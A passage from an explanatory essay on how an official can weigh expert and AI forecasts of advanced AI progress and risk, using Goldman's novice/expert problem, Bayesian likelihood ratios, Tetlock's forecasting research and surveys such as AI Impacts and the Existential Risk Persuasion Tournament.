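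Hansson also wants experts to communicate more clearly with the people who rely on them. His 2004 article describes one source of misunderstanding, which is that scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists. This keeps doubtful results out of the textbooks. But a scientist who reports "no proof" that a chemical is harmful may have seen worrying results that fall short of that standard, and an official might reasonably act on them. So the official should ask what the experts suspect as well as what they can prove.

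His last suggestion is to test the experts. Before running a trial, the company could ask each engineer to predict the result in writing. This is the most promising of the strategies, but it works only when the answers arrive in time.

### Judging the arguments

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

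Laypeople can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. But a layperson can still follow a debate. If one engineer answers every point her opponent makes, and her opponent never manages to answer hers, Goldman takes this as some evidence that she knows more, even for a listener who can't tell whether her answers are correct.

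This is hard to apply when one side bluffs. Imagine an engineer who replies instantly to everything, with nonsense that only another engineer would recognize. An honest opponent who stops to think, or admits that a point is difficult, will look worse. Goldman concedes that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. A written exchange is a better test, because the opponent has time to explain what was wrong with a reply, and the layperson can see whether the bluffer has an answer to the explanation.

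*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) grants that Goldman has good reasons for judging the experts instead of the issue itself, but doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified opinion this way. That doubt is reasonable if they want to know which expert is right. But an official may only need to adjust a probability, and weak evidence can be enough to justify that.

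### How much a warning is worth

Suppose the official starts with a 10 percent probability that the AI system is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9, and an expert then warns that it is unsafe. The effect of the warning depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. If this expert warns about 80 percent of unsafe systems and 20 percent of safe ones, the ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 percent. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 such systems, the expert would warn about 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones, so 80 of the 260 warnings would be correct.

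| What the official hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10% |
| One warning | 4 | 31% |
| Three independent warnings | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 88% |
| Three warnings that repeat one source | 4 | 31% |
| A warning from someone who would warn whatever the truth | 1 | 10% |
| A warning from someone who may be uninformative (even chance) | 1.86 | 17% |

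The last row is for an official who isn't sure that the expert knows anything. The expert is equally likely to be as good as the one above or to give a warning half the time regardless of whether the system is safe. The probability of a warning is then 65 percent if the system is unsafe (the average of 80 and 50) and 35 percent if it is safe (the average of 20 and 50). Dividing 65 by 35 gives 1.86. The warning is still informative, but doubt about the expert removes about two-thirds of the increase from 10 to 31 percent.

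Multiplying the ratios, as in the row with 64, is correct only if the experts are independent, meaning that whether the system is safe or unsafe, one expert's warning doesn't make another's more likely. Engineers can also wrongly assume independence. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, imagines an accident that happens only if two safety valves both fail, each with a 1-in-500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 250,000, but one careless maintenance crew or one overheated room could disable both valves.

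### When numbers count

Goldman argues that a view with more experts behind it doesn't always deserve more trust. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since their beliefs are the same, but someone who has already asked the guru learns nothing by asking a follower.

The mathematics shows why. If experts X and Y both warn, the combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X multiplied by this fraction:

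P(Y warns, given that X warns and the system is unsafe) / P(Y warns, given that X warns and the system is safe)

A blind follower always joins in, so the fraction is 1/1 and the second warning adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y joins in only 40 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, because the fraction is then 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

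Y can meet this condition by running a separate test or by reading X's report critically. Suppose Y would endorse X's warning 90 percent of the time if it is correct and 60 percent of the time if it is mistaken. The fraction is then 1.5, so the two warnings together have a ratio of 6, and the official's probability rises to 40 percent. One warning alone would raise it to 31 percent, and two fully independent warnings would raise it to 64 percent.

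The philosopher John Pollock replied to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they have evidence against it, and so may count experts by default. Goldman answered that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other, and that a layperson can know this. Goldman's argument is stronger, because independence is a strong assumption and a mistake about it can turn 31 percent into 88 percent. But scientists have reasons to criticize one another's work, and in a field where they do, it is reasonable to guess that there is some independence.

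The evidence can even favor the side with fewer experts. Suppose five experts warn the official, but four of them are repeating the fifth, while two others examine the system separately and find it safe. The five warnings have a combined ratio of 4. If the two dissenters are as reliable as the original expert, each reassurance has a ratio of 20/80, or 1/4. The product is 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4, which lowers the official's probability from 10 percent to under 3 percent. In a less artificial example from Goldman, if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, a layperson who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to switch to the creationist view.

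### Credentials and interests

Goldman's third source, other experts' assessment of an expert's competence, includes degrees and licenses. Established members of a field award these to people who have learned its methods and accept its basic findings. Goldman therefore treats credentials as a form of agreement, and they have the same weakness, because a field that is mistaken about its basic findings will give credentials to people who share the mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had much less expertise than their many credentials suggested.

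Doubts about a whole field are worse than doubts about one person, because consulting more experts from the field may not reduce them. Suppose it is equally likely that a field's experts are as good as the one in the table and that their training makes them warn about every system. One warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the official's probability that the system is unsafe from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Three warnings together have the same ratio, because the chance that all three experts warn is 75.6 percent if the system is unsafe and 50.4 percent if it is safe. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the field were sound, but it also makes it more likely that the field warns about everything. The official would do better to find out whether these experts have ever approved a system.

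An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to study their more promising drugs, but it would be odd to ignore the gap.

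An expert with a stake in the outcome can still provide evidence, and some of it may be unusually strong. For example, an engineer who earns more if the AI system goes on sale might warn about only 40 percent of unsafe systems and 5 percent of safe ones. A warning from this engineer is 8 times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe, so it raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to 47 percent. A reassurance lowers it only to about 6.6 percent, whereas one from the disinterested expert would lower it to 2.7 percent. In the release example, the probability must be below 4.3 percent to justify going ahead, so only the disinterested expert's reassurance would be enough.

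The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2017) similarly advises finding an expert who leans the other way when trying to persuade skeptics. He had noticed that experts on a proposed American health law disagreed about facts as well as priorities, and that their views of the facts tended to match what they cared about. Experts on AI have interests on several sides, from shares in AI companies to careers built on warning about AI. A dispute is hard to judge when every expert in it has some interest, because a layperson then has to estimate how strong each interest is.

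### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence available to a layperson. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a subject can sometimes tell whether an expert's past answers were correct, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and obvious at another. In the year 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a mechanic's repairs work.

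A correct answer is also better evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers. Someone could easily get a yes-or-no question right by luck. A person who guesses at ten such questions has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least eight right, so about five or six of every 100 guessers will look like experts. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when a doctor picks the right drug from thousands. Goldman adds that a few experts with good track records can give us reason to trust many more people, because they can train others and judge their work.

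A juror can't collect the records of the experts who testify, and many experts have none to collect. Records on questions about AI progress exist but are short. The greater difficulty is that an official who must act this year can't wait for the answer to the question that matters. In Goldman's eclipse example, nobody waits until 2130 to decide whether to believe astronomers, because they have predicted many earlier eclipses correctly by a method that works the same way for the next one.

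### Where expertise develops

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition is often wrong. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied people whose intuition is often right, such as fire crew commanders. They expected to disagree about most things, but when they wrote a joint article in 2009, they found that they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have stable relationships between the signs a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test is positive, and researchers who interviewed them about particular cases found that they were relying on signs the medical literature had not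 yet described. A trader who predicts the price of a single stock doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

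Meeting the conditions for expertise in one task doesn't make a person an expert in another. Auditors can be good at checking accounts and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. They think it also explains some overconfidence. A financial analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments may feel just as sure of long-term ones, where feedback is late, rare and ambiguous.

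Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, similarly find that experts often give poor probabilities when they lack relevant data or don't learn how their earlier estimates turned out. A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. This is too sweeping, because it fits the second group of professions much better than the first. The official therefore needs to know which group an AI forecaster resembles.

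Simple formulas often predict as well as experts or better. One analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, found formulas more accurate in 63, experts more accurate in 8, and no difference in 65. The formulas did better partly because they treat the same information the same way every time. But building a formula requires a set of similar past cases, so formulas can't replace experts in forecasting an event that has never happened.

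### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, and he began collecting their predictions and waiting for the results. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. They made predictions inside and outside their own fields, and he scored the probabilities they gave as well as whether they were right. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000, probably because a typical question had three possible answers and the larger number includes a probability for each.

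Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, sums up Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts by saying that their forecasts were barely better than those of chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock himself puts more stress on overconfidence. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says the study's major finding is that political experts think they know many things they don't. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says that knowledge of a subject increased the experts' confidence more than their accuracy, and that a simple rule predicting that recent trends would continue did better than the experts.

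Some experts did better than others, though. Tetlock called people who see everything through one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many small ideas and distrust big ones foxes. Foxes were more accurate and more willing to change their minds. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59 percent of the amount Bayesian updating required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19 percent. If Bayesian updating required a move from 30 to 80 percent, a typical fox would end up near 60 and a typical hedgehog near 40.

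Political forecasting is not pure chance, because foxes had a lasting advantage over hedgehogs and Tetlock later found superforecasters. Kahneman and Klein are more pessimistic. Experienced experts in the study did no better at long-term forecasts than people who merely read newspapers, so they blame the environment and call the task "simply impossible". To illustrate the role of chance, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

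That advantage is real but modest. Harford describes an index of forecasting accuracy on which always answering "50 percent" scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. An ordinary person averages 62.8 and a typical superforecaster 68.9. The best specialized AI forecasters now reach 68.8, although they answered different questions. So political events are partly predictable, at least over short periods, and predicting them takes a different skill from knowing a lot about politics.

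### Forecasting an event that has never happened

Some people have predicted first-time events successfully. When engineers planned the first moon landing, the event was new but the environment was regular. Gravity works the same way on the moon as on Earth, and the engineers could test each engine before the flight. Someone forecasting the first AI system that can replace family doctors would need a similar regularity, such as a stable relationship between scores on medical tests and safe work with patients. If that relationship keeps changing, even a steady rise in test scores is not a reliable basis for the forecast.

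The forecaster can't get feedback on the event itself, so they would have to build a record on smaller events that resolve sooner, such as next year's hospital trials. The official still needs a reason to think that the skill carries over, because someone who forecasts trials well may forecast the end of a profession badly, just as someone good at forecasting rain may be bad at forecasting hail. That reason is stronger if the forecaster uses the same method for both, as astronomers do with eclipses, and weaker if the long-term forecast depends on a step that never comes up in the short-term ones. Hansson's 2005 article recommends keeping probabilities that come from experts' estimates apart from those that come from observed frequencies. A forecaster who did this would show the official which steps in the argument are guesses.

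Tetlock's findings suggest that the forecaster should also write down, before the trials, which results would change the long-term forecast and by how much. An official can then see, years before the main question resolves, whether the forecaster revises the forecast as promised, like a fox, or defends it, like a hedgehog.

Most people who forecast advanced AI only partly meet these requirements, and the official may well decide there is an even chance that a given forecaster is uninformative. A warning from that forecaster raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 10 percent to 17 percent, and a reassurance lowers it to 5.6 percent. Both figures are above the 4.3 percent threshold for release, so the official should wait whatever this one forecaster advises. A second reassurance would lower the probability to about 3.1 percent and change the decision, provided the second forecaster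 had not simply taken it from the first one's report.

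## Who counts as an expert on advanced AI, and why experts disagree

Five groups regularly forecast advanced AI: machine-learning researchers, people at AI companies, safety researchers, economists and superforecasters. A forecast involves AI's capabilities, their effects and people's responses, and none of these groups specializes in all three.

### Five groups and their interests

| Group | What they know best | What they know that others don't | What they stand to gain |
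|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Capabilities, especially which methods work | Unpublished results and failed experiments | Grants and prestige for their field |
| Company staff and leaders | Capabilities, and their own company's plans | Unreleased models, budgets and incidents | Share value, investment, favorable rules |
| Safety researchers | How AI systems fail or escape control | Sometimes, tests of models before release | Funding and influence, which grow with concern |
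| Economists | Effects on jobs and output, and how firms respond | Occasionally, company data | Reputations built on earlier theories |
| Superforecasters | Turning mixed evidence into probabilities | Usually nothing | Paid work and a name for accuracy |

The groups overlap, since many safety researchers work for AI companies. The official should probably listen most to people inside the companies about what models will do next year, because they see those models first. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

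Inside information seems to help less with longer forecasts. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI progress. One of them, Stephanie Chan, has worked in AI for a decade and says its speed surprises her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions." By Steele and Stefánsson's test, anyone who expects to be surprised in the same direction again should already have updated further.

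Company leaders' interests can push their forecasts in different directions. A leader who is raising money gains from predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon. When a government is considering restrictions, the same leader may want to sound reassuring, or alarming if the restrictions would burden smaller rivals more. Sacks suspects Amodei of sounding alarming for that reason.

The other groups' interests are easier to overlook. Safety organizations raise money from people who think the danger is large. Narayanan and Kapoor have built their reputations on criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, and would lose some standing if those claims came true. The Forecasting Research Institute depends on funders who think forecasts are worth having, and the company Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters.

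O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, recommend skepticism toward anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they assess. Applied strictly, this would leave the official almost no experts to consult. It might even exclude O'Donovan and colleagues, whose university center studies responsible innovation and who conclude that AI needs more public dialogue. It is better to ask how likely each person would be to say the same thing if it were false. Employees who ask for tools to slow down their own industry put the value of their shares at some risk, so their warning is stronger evidence than a similar one from someone whose job depends on giving warnings.

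Surveys question machine-learning researchers most often, but few of them work on forecasting. In the largest such survey of 2023, only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when machines will become smarter than people. Their expertise may be "fractionated", covering some tasks in their field but not others, like that of the auditors Kahneman and Klein describe, who could check accounts but not spot fraud.

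### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

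| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can take over every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions and calming patients. If machines did every task better, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The 50 percent dates for tasks and for occupations should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. No respondent gave inconsistent answers, because each saw only one of the questions. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views.

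Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that the two groups were prepared differently. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest case probably pushed their dates back. The people asked about tasks did no such exercise, and they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

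*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats both sets of answers as estimates of the same event and pools them, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The pooled forecast is probably a fairer picture of what the researchers believe than either set of answers alone, but it doesn't show which wording drew better forecasts.

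The survey also varied the form of each question about dates. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the milestone, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The rest gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years can say so in either form. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

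People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years forecast an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years. When people were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the forecast was 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so an official who reads only that date won't learn that the form of the question alone can double the forecast wait. The gap may arise because people asked for years start from the present and don't move far enough from it, or because people asked for probabilities are reluctant to give high ones, but nobody has shown that either explanation is right.

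Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed almost the same. The combined date for tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then dropped to 2047 in little more than a year. Even the slower of the two framings in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

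Differing definitions also make forecasts from different sources harder to compare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s, well before the survey's 2047. But it defines that term as matching people at *most* economically valuable work, a much lower bar than the survey's standard of every task.

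### Small changes to the question about extinction

Questions about catastrophe are just as sensitive. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and lists the answers in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
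| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the median estimate for it is twice as high. This may be partly because people like round numbers. When many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent, a slight shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The two means are closer together than the medians. People may also find a specific cause easier to imagine than "AI advances."

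Other wordings have had far larger effects. The Forecasting Research Institute gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, responds in the project's *FAQ* that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her response is a good reason to think the researchers mean what they write, but it is less reassuring about the public's answers, which apparently depend heavily on how the question is asked.

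Readers can also misunderstand a survey question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and others every month. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. One expert might answer 23 percent because they were sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose that scenario. Another might give the same answer because they saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody would. Only the second expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance in the ordinary sense. After a critic pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

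### Who answers surveys

Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought extinction impossible, the true median estimate of its probability would be zero. Grace can't rule this out by arithmetic, so she relies on indirect evidence. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of advanced AI had a median of 5 percent, the same as respondents overall, so worried people probably didn't produce the median by volunteering in large numbers.

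Some critics object to the questions more than to the sample. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions in earlier surveys reflected the outlook of people worried about existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on such risks. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the funding went to $50 payments meant to attract people with no special interest in the topic. This addresses the suspicion that someone biased the answers, but funders and researchers who share a concern can also affect a survey by choosing to ask about it.

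O’Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism. They think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024 they ran their own survey, with 4,260 usable responses, and asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. (Their stated response rate is 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. The usable responses come to about 4 percent of the people invited.)

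They present the 3 percent as a correction to the attention that extinction gets, and it does show that few researchers have extinction uppermost in their minds. But it doesn't contradict the median of 5 percent, because a researcher can give extinction a 1-in-20 chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain and already happening. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. The general mood was also similar in the two surveys. In one, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI at least balance the risks, and in the other, 68 percent thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. Most AI researchers seem to be optimists who don't rule out a disaster, though headlines about either survey can report only the optimism or only the risk.

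### How far apart the experts are

Averages hide two kinds of uncertainty. Each expert may be unsure, and the experts may disagree with one another. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), roughly half of the variation in its forecasts lies within individuals and half between them. Analysts can separate the two because, when every expert gives a whole distribution and counts equally,

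total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates.

Suppose one expert expects a milestone around 2040 and another around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The central estimates are each 10 years from their average of 2050, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 years. If the two experts talked until they agreed on 2050, without becoming any surer, the standard deviation would fall only to 10 years, about 70 percent of the original.

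Experts can disagree widely even about a definite event. The panel forecast whether, by 2040, AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the probability below 30 percent, and a quarter put it above 81 percent.

In June 2026 the institute published the panel's dates for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. An expert who gives the milestone a 70 percent chance this century, and 2050 as the median date if it happens, therefore gives it only a 35 percent chance by 2050. The panel's dates are no earlier than the AI Impacts date of 2047, even though they are two and a half years more recent and leave out physical work. The surveys asked different people differently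 worded questions, so this comparison doesn't show that anyone's expectations moved back, and comparing dates across such surveys is a risky way to find a trend.

Experts disagree about later effects partly because they disagree about capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon compress as much AI progress as occurred between 2018 and 2024 into two years. The median probability was 20 percent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The superforecasters' estimate therefore seems low largely because they doubt that such systems will arrive soon, and less because they doubt what the systems would do.

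Even people who agree about AI's capabilities disagree about what will follow from them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected them later. It also notes that large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to broader social effects. So people can predict the same test scores for next year but differ by decades on when AI will transform the economy. Engineers can't settle this disagreement by knowing more about the models, and economists have no earlier case of machines that do research to learn from.

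### A panel of risk specialists

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and answer again. This study had three rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to famous colleagues, and repetition is meant to remove disagreements caused by misreading a definition.

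The experts judged 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities. Even assuming practical safety measures, they put five risks above 10 percent.

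These figures look far more alarming than the 5 percent for extinction, but "catastrophic" has a milder meaning here. It includes harms of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at the different thresholds may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10 percent.

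An official also can't treat the risks as separate. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, and probably few of the experts would accept that figure for the next five years. The risks overlap, so one event could count under several headings. For example, someone might use a model's dangerous capabilities to build a weapon. The study is more useful for ranking the risks, which was its purpose, than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. It also has possible conflicts of interest. A large Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, although it had no influence on the analysis, and some panelists may work for organizations that develop AI or lobby about it.

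### Two attempts to make the sides agree

A Delphi study lets experts see one another's reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also rewarded participants for persuading one another. The organizers, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, brought together superforecasters and specialists in various dangers. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and then in mixed teams, where they had months to argue. Grace and colleagues report the median probability each group gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100.

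| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

Neither side moved much toward the other. The AI experts' final estimate of the risk was still about eight times the superforecasters', so people who cite the tournament can choose the number they prefer. Saeri and colleagues, for instance, write that its forecasters put the risk at roughly 3 percent, but that was the AI experts' figure, and the superforecasters were the larger group.

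The difference may partly reflect the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, since the specialists may have been worried about AI before they knew much about it. The superforecasters had earned their title on questions that resolve within a year or two, where forecasters are usually right to assume that the world will change slowly. That habit could mislead them about a technology that changes fast.

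The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study. In 2023 it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and forecasting. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

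The skeptics changed their forecasts as if everything they had heard was about 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. For the concerned group, this likelihood ratio was about 0.75. Those are tiny changes for eight weeks' work. Moving a person from 0.1 percent to 25 percent takes a ratio of 333, which would require more than four independent warnings like those in the earlier table, each with a ratio of 4.

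Evidence that both sides accept can widen the gap between their percentages. If an incident is four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, a skeptic's estimate of the probability that the world is dangerous should rise from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and a concerned person's from 25 to 57 percent. The gap between them then grows from about 25 percentage points to almost 57.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. None would be expected to close more than a small part of the gap. Most of the disagreement was about how the world generally works. The skeptics thought that drastic change is usually slow and that humanity is hard to kill, while the concerned group thought that the arrival of something more intelligent than people makes the historical record a poor guide. The two groups' forecasts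 for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The skeptics gave AI about a 30 percent chance of causing extinction or some other very bad outcome for humanity, and the concerned group about 40 percent. For these people, at least, the dispute was largely about timing, which matters to an official who has to act this decade.

Because the experts failed to persuade each other, the official can't wait for them to reach a consensus through discussion. Both sides may still have been reasonable.

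### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might seem a useful alternative to experts who disagree, since they have no financial or career interests to protect. Some now forecast well. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly gives AI systems new questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training. In July 2026 the institute reported that the best AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters.

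Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters' scores come from one set of questions answered in 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer sets ever since. To compare the scores, the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. If the 2026 questions were slightly easier than it estimated, the AI systems would look slightly too good, and the reported difference is small enough for that to matter. Superforecasters in 2026 could also use AI tools that did not exist in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but it is right about the baseline. A new round with people and AI systems answering the same questions would settle the matter cheaply. Whatever the result, the AI systems have been improving quickly, unlike the human forecasters.

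An AI system's matching superforecasters on such questions is little evidence of how well it can forecast extinction or events in 2050. The questions scored so far resolved within a couple of years, and many concern things with long records, such as prices and elections. A system that does as well as superforecasters on these questions has earned the same trust, but like them it has no record on longer-term questions. It may also have acquired its skill differently, so the reasons to think a careful human forecaster's habits carry over to longer-term questions might not apply to it.

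On long-range questions, AI systems agree with one another much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the first of the AI Impacts questions about extinction. The median answer was 10 percent, twice the human researchers' median, and the middle 90 percent of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent.

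An official should not count this as 241 independent opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text, including the surveys and arguments described above, and developers train them in similar ways. They are closer to the followers of Goldman's guru, who all take their views from one person, although nobody knows exactly where the models' shared views come from. The models are also not as free of interests as they first appear. They have no financial stake in AI, but the companies that decide how to train them do, and how that training affects a model's answer about the danger of AI is still an open question.

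## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

An official who can't settle the experts' dispute by argument can still compare their predictions with what happened. People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since at least 1950, when Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for human 30 percent of the time in a test of conversation.

### Always twenty years away

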